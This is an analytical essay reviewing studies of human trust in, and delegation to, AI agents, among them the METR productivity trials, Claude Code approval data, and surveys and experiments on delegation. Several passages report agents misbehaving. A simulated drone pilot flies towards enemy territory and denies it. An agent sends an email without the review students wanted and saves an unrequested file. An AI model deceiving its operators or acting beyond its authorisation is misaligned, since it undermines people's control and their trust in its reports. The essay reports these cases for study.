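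Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, photographing targets and coping with faults the researchers introduced. After the fourth and tenth missions, participants answered 25 questions about trust in the pilot and in each other. The researchers then sorted teams into low, medium and high performers, leaving out two that had scored well but overcome few faults.

McNeese and colleagues conclude that low-performing teams trusted the agent less, but their evidence is weak. Average trust across all the questions did not differ significantly between the three groups (*p* = 0.72). The difference in trust towards the agent rests on one statement, about whether participants would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Low performers averaged 3.31 out of 5 on it, medium performers 4.35 and high performers 3.79, and only the low and medium groups differed significantly. Comparing three groups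 on 25 questions means 75 comparisons, of which about four would reach significance by chance. The paper also describes the answer scale in two opposite directions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Trust in the agent fell from 4.09 to 3.54 between the two questionnaires. The timing probably matters, because everyone answered the second questionnaire shortly after a simulated cyber-attack. In the last ten minutes of the tenth mission, the researchers simulated an attack in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied doing so, and only 41 per cent of teams dealt with it. The fall in trust may therefore reflect the attack more than a gradual loss of confidence over ten missions.

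Trust and performance could correlate reliably even if neither affected the other in the expected way. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot advised people whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. The robot followed a script, so everyone with the same version got the same sequence of correct and incorrect advice. Differences in outcome among them came from their decisions to follow or ignore it.

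People who made better decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, meaning more concerned for their welfare. The researchers accounted for the robot's version and how often each person followed its advice. People who got ten percentage points more decisions right rated its benevolence about 0.30 points higher on a seven-point scale in the first experiment (199 people) and 0.45 points higher in the second (159 people). The evidence that they also rated its ability and integrity higher was weaker and less consistent.

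Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's satisfaction with the outcome affects their opinion of the robot. It could also be that people who liked the robot paid more attention to its explanations and so made better decisions. But if Gurney and colleagues are right, a skilled team will tend to rate its agent highly regardless of what the agent contributes. Aircraft teams that performed well might then trust their pilot more just because they were pleased with the result.

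In the Overcooked experiment, players on higher-scoring teams tended to credit the agent with less of the work, so success does not raise every rating of an agent. People can evidently consider an agent kind or trustworthy even when they recognise that they did most of the work themselves.

### Believed and measured speed in software work

Unlike game players, who see their score, people at work often cannot tell how they would have done without an agent. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks from their own software projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

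Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but developers believed it had saved them about a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis that allows for the usual variation between repeated trials, puts the probability of an average slowdown at 66 to 79 per cent.

The developers could easily have misjudged the effect because they did each task only once. Someone who fixes a bug in two hours with AI never finds out whether it would have taken 90 minutes without it. Working with AI may also have felt easier, and the developers may have mistaken less effort for less time. The users in *Plan-Then-Execute* who misjudged plausible plans had a related problem, because they had to assess each plan before seeing whether it worked.

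In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report on METR's follow-up trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 people | +19% | +2% to +39% |
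| Late 2025, 10 of the same people | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new people | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates suggest that AI was now saving time, but both intervals include no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do about half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

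This matters for any comparison of acceptability with results, because people's opinion of the agent determined which results the researchers could measure. Suppose AI saves 4 per cent of the time on the tasks that developers submit and 50 per cent on the tasks they hold back. If they hold back a fifth of all tasks of equal length, the true average saving is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50 = 13.2 per cent

but the trial would find only 4. In this case people's enthusiasm would be justified, and the apparent decoupling would come from the experiment.

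Developers gave up paid work rather than do it without AI, which is good evidence that they found AI acceptable but weaker evidence of how much time it saved them. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People may well prefer a tool that makes work more pleasant even if it saves them no time.

METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each spent up to eight hours making the same AI training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had the same task and the use of AI, so reluctance to work without AI was less likely to distort the result. The pilot cannot show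 how much either model helps compared with no AI.

### Self-reported gains in 2026

People's estimates of their own gains from AI have grown quickly. In a survey that METR (2026) ran from February to April, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, but they estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The two can differ because AI makes some less important tasks quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, saving a lot of time on something the project hardly needed.

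METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or merely more cautious. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month.

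The gap between reported and measured gains was much larger at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in October 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence because staff had answered quick polls with little thought and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

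The two figures measure different things and could both be roughly right. If AI makes half of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the speed-up for the whole job is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.85

An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run. But outsiders cannot easily check METR's estimate. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

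People may also value an agent highly even though it often fails. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep their coding agents for three months (median answers to two separate questions). Yet in October the agents completed only an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

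These preferences are reasonable if failures are cheap to detect. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If she tries the agent first and redoes the task whenever it fails, her average time is

20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes

which saves about a third. The agent would be worth trying as long as checking took less than about 83 minutes. If she could not tell good work from bad, she might like the agent just as much, but more than half of the work she accepted would be wrong.

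## Delegation to AI agents in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, people delegate to an AI agent by changing a setting, granting a permission or typing a request. A programmer may let a coding agent run commands without asking first, and a traveller may give a browser agent access to the account she uses to book flights. The companies that run these agents can count millions of these actions, but they rarely know why people took them.

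| Record | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Sessions or actions that go ahead without the person's consent to each step | Whether the person was watching, and whether they chose the setting |
| Interruptions | Times the person stops the agent in the middle of its work | Mistakes the person missed, and the reason for stopping |
| Access to accounts and files | What the agent is able to do | What the person wants it to do |
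| Requests | Tasks people gave the agent | Tasks they kept for themselves |

Access is probably the least informative of the four, because people grant it once and it then covers many tasks. An employee who connects her email so that an agent can find an old invoice may also have given it the ability to email her clients, which she might never want.

### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a person's instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that experienced users let it act without asking for approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared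 with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. New users stopped the agent in about 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), and experienced users in about 9 per cent.

Experienced users hand over more control than beginners, but they also take it back more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check every action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and it matches the pattern that Chiatti and colleagues regard as good oversight.

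Automatic approval may have risen partly because people who used it were more likely to keep using the product. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent, although nobody has changed the setting. The most experienced users were unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session would show how much individuals changed.

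The rise in interruptions is ambiguous too, because longer turns give people more opportunities to interrupt. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of prompting an interruption, people will interrupt 4.9 per cent of turns with five actions and 9.6 per cent of turns with ten. Experienced users might therefore interrupt more turns just because they give the agent longer tasks. The agent's quality also matters. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

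Many interruptions have little to do with distrust. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32 per cent, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, people wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program. In a further 7 per cent, they had received enough help to carry on alone and may have been satisfied with the agent.

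Neither record shows who made the important decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People delegated about 30 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do) and 80 per cent of the execution decisions (how to do it) to the agent.

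People with more expertise in the task also got more work from the agent per instruction. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about twelve per prompt from an expert. If experts are more confident in their own ability, the classic model of trust and self-confidence would predict that they delegate less. Expertise may increase delegation here because it helps people specify a task and check the result. Experts who would rather write the code themselves also don't appear in the data.

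### Defaults and routine approval

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to carry out an action, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many people click without reading. But most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, so a careful person would have approved nearly all of them too. The rejected plans show that users do push back when a decision seems worth their attention. Either way, someone approving her two-hundredth command of the day is hardly judging the agent afresh, so her approval is weak evidence of how acceptable she finds it.

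On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. People who had set a different default kept it, but for everyone else, a session without manual approval may mean only that they did not change the setting. Switching back to manual approval is now more informative, because the user has to change the setting to do it.

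### Who uses agents, and for what

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of a general-purpose agent. The agent is the assistant built into Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and it can edit documents, send emails and buy things on a person's behalf. The researchers analysed hundreds of millions of queries from millions of users between 9 July and 22 October 2025, and counted those that had the agent carry out a task on a website rather than answer a question.

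About 55 per cent of these queries were for personal purposes, 30 per cent for work and 16 per cent for education. The five most common tasks, which made up about 35 per cent of the queries, were helping with exercises, summarising research, creating or editing documents, filtering products and finding research information. None of these requires the agent to spend money or contact anyone. This is consistent with people keeping irreversible steps for themselves, but people also look at many more products than they buy, so the figures don't show that anyone deliberately held back the purchase.

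How much control a user appears to delegate also depends partly on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, notes that Comet proceeds on its own once started, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. Two people equally willing to give up control can therefore leave different usage records if they use different products.

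Early users of Comet used its agent much more than later ones. People in the first group to get access, in July, were twice as likely to use the agent as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone in October. They also made nine times as many agentic queries per person, or about 4.5 times as many per person who used the agent at all. Some of this gap may be due to time, since the July group had 105 days to make queries and the October group had 20. Enthusiasm probably matters too, because the July group consisted of selected people from a waiting list and subscribers to a $200-a-month plan. Yang and colleagues also found more use in richer and better-educated countries, and people in digital technology jobs made up 28 per cent of those who used the agent.

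Agent users were still a small minority of AI users in mid-2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of OpenAI's agent Codex with use of its chatbot ChatGPT. Over 28 days, fewer than 1 per cent of active users with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent of those with accounts through an organisation and almost all OpenAI workers. The few personal users were so active that Codex produced 16.5 per cent of the text that the two products generated for personal accounts. Estimates of how much the public delegates therefore depend heavily on whether they are based on users or text.

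Johnston and colleagues argue that such large differences between groups with access to the same models must reflect their circumstances, such as access to files, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the work. OpenAI's workers have no usage limits and their employer makes the product, so their near-universal use is weak evidence that other people would find the agent acceptable. Low use can also mean that an agent has little to offer. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of agent configurations on the software-sharing site GitHub, found that adoption across occupations depended more on whether current AI tools could handle the work than on wages or education.

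A more basic problem is that usage data can't give a delegation rate, because a company can count the tasks people handed to the agent but not the ones they considered handing over and then did themselves. If a woman thinks about letting Comet pay her rent and decides against it, the logs don't record her decision. They also leave out people who never installed the agent, and they don't show why people delegated a task. The request would look the same whether someone was curious, short of time or following an employer's orders.

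### What people say they would delegate

Surveys can ask about tasks people would keep for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports answers from 289 adults in the United States, collected between April and July 2026. Each person judged nine tasks from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. This wording partly separates acceptability from doubts about the agent's ability, which usage data cannot do.

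Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent, with the rest spread between "a little" and "a lot". For communication, 25 per cent of answers favoured complete automation. For mental health and emotional support, 10 per cent favoured complete automation and 32 per cent favoured none. For personal finance, the figures were 17 per cent and 19 per cent.

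Trust in the agent for the particular task was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more desired automation on another five-point scale. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. General attitude to AI made no significant difference once the researchers had accounted for these judgements. It may still matter indirectly, since someone who likes AI will probably trust it more with each task, but the result suggests that a person's overall opinion of AI agents is a poor guide to what they will hand over.

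Wheeler and colleagues conclude from their survey that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work while the person stays involved or keeps the final say. For example, one respondent wanted an agent to find an appointment time but ask before confirming it. The survey gives less evidence that people want the final say than that they want to stay involved. In written answers about how the AI should do a task, 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration, but only 9 per cent explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what it did. That question was not about approval, however, so people who wanted it may not have thought to mention it.

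The survey also asked how much people would pay for an automated version of a task. The median answer was $5 a month, and about 30 per cent of answers were zero. The respondents were not typical of the public. All had used AI before, 62 per cent viewed it positively and 88 per cent considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. By contrast, in a 2025 national survey by the Pew Research Center, half of US adults felt more worry than enthusiasm about the spread of AI into everyday life, and most wished they had a greater say in how it affects them. Pew asked about AI in general, so its results don't show how many people would refuse an agent, but they suggest that the views of keen users shouldn't be taken as those of the public.

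The 15 per cent who wanted complete automation in the survey should not be compared with the 20 to 40 per cent of Claude Code sessions that ran on automatic approval. The survey asked people with some experience of AI about everyday tasks, while the sessions came from people who had chosen a programming tool. Comparing stated and observed delegation fairly would require the same people doing the same task.

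### Sending an email

An experiment with 20 computer science students comes close to such a comparison. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had each student complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how well it had gone, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

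| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust ratings were higher than ratings of the wish for approval on every task except the email. The two ratings measure different things, so the gap between them means little in itself. The wish for approval was also significantly higher for the email than for each of the other tasks. This difference is more informative because the same people were judging the same agent less than an hour apart.

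All 20 students had used the agent for the email, so a delegation rate calculated from usage logs would be 100 per cent for the task on which they most wanted to keep control. One student had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, which is regret that the agent acted without the authorisation people would have wanted, even if it did the job well.

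The evidence for regret is weaker than the evidence for wanting approval. In their written comments, all 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, but the researchers had asked them to name the most confusing or risky part of the task. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have been disappointment with the result. Disappointment does not easily explain the wish for approval, because the schedule had the second-lowest rating and students wanted no more approval for it than for the three tasks rated higher.

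Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust more because an action is irreversible and visible to others than because its stakes are high. Students were happy to let the agent check their submission unsupervised, although the researchers classed this as the task with the highest stakes. But the agent only identified the file, and the student could look at it before submitting, so the experiment mainly compares an agent that acts with one that advises. All the students also did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without a preview. To separate the effects of stakes and reversibility, researchers could have the agent send both trivial and important messages, with a recall button in half the cases.

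Whether the agent discloses its actions also matters. When the agent planned the schedule, it also saved a file that nobody had asked for, and 8 of the 20 students expressed surprise. They had not known what the agent was doing, and irreversibility cannot explain their reaction because a file is easy to delete.

Even with these limits, the results make it doubtful that an agent has a single level of acceptability. Suppose a woman lets her agent search files unsupervised but insists on approving every email. If she gives it 95 searches and 5 emails in a week, 95 per cent of its tasks run without her approval. If she gives it 50 of each the next week, the figure falls to 50 per cent, although her opinion of the agent hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore describe the tasks behind a delegation rate and report separate rates for reversible and irreversible tasks.

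Existing usage data contain very few irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent. A model made these estimates from limited context, and the 73 per cent figure is probably too high. But if the estimates are roughly right, the data mostly show how willing people are to delegate actions they can undo.

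### Comfort that grows with use

People often become more comfortable with an agent as they use it. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that organises a series of talks by emailing the speakers. Ten people used it over two days in a simulation where AI programs played the speakers, and three more trials used real events. The agent proposes a plan, and the organiser approves it and edits the emails. If something unexpected happens, such as a speaker asking to present by video, the agent stops to ask the organiser and saves the answer as a rule for next time.

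Participants became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the agent more. They still wanted control over unusual cases and actions that depended on context, which again suggests that people judge the task as well as the agent.

People may have grown more comfortable with the agent for at least two reasons. It was learning each person's rules and writing style, so it may have suited them better by the second day, which would justify its higher acceptability. They may also have become used to approving its proposals and begun to read them less carefully. With only ten people, and an agent that changed as they used it, the rise in comfort alone cannot separate these explanations. Long and colleagues could separate them by preventing the agent from learning for half of the participants and giving everyone an unsuitable email to approve near the end. People who approved proposals out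 of habit would be more likely to let it through.

### An agent that staff did not choose

Employers can also lead workers to delegate to AI agents without accepting them. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company. An agent in the teams' group chats and shared documents could file bug reports, schedule meetings and message people without being asked. Over five months, it took part in more than 41,000 conversational turns across more than 20 teams.

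Those totals don't show how sharply opinions were divided. One person called the agent a "lifesaver", while another felt it had been "thrust upon us" and resented its interruptions. People who felt they had a say in how the team used the agent tended to forgive its mistakes and keep experimenting. Qadri and colleagues conclude that imposing an agent makes people less willing to use it. The interviews support this, but people who already disliked the agent may also have been more inclined to remember it as imposed. The researchers deliberately recruited both supporters and critics, so the interviews don't measure how common either view was.

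One participant could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive private messages from the agent, although every team member had signed an agreement before it joined and it could send such messages only to people on an approved list. A company that counted signatures or permissions would have recorded consent that this person did not feel had been given.

Several participants thought an agent should earn its freedom to act, as a new employee does. One team restricted its agent to low-stakes work in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct any mistakes. How much the team delegated therefore reflected its judgement about which errors it could tolerate.

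Others avoided the agent without formally rejecting it. One began to ignore it after learning not to trust it, and some people moved sensitive conversations, including those about hiring, to chats without the agent. The agent's logs would not contain those conversations, and the company would still count the teams among its users.
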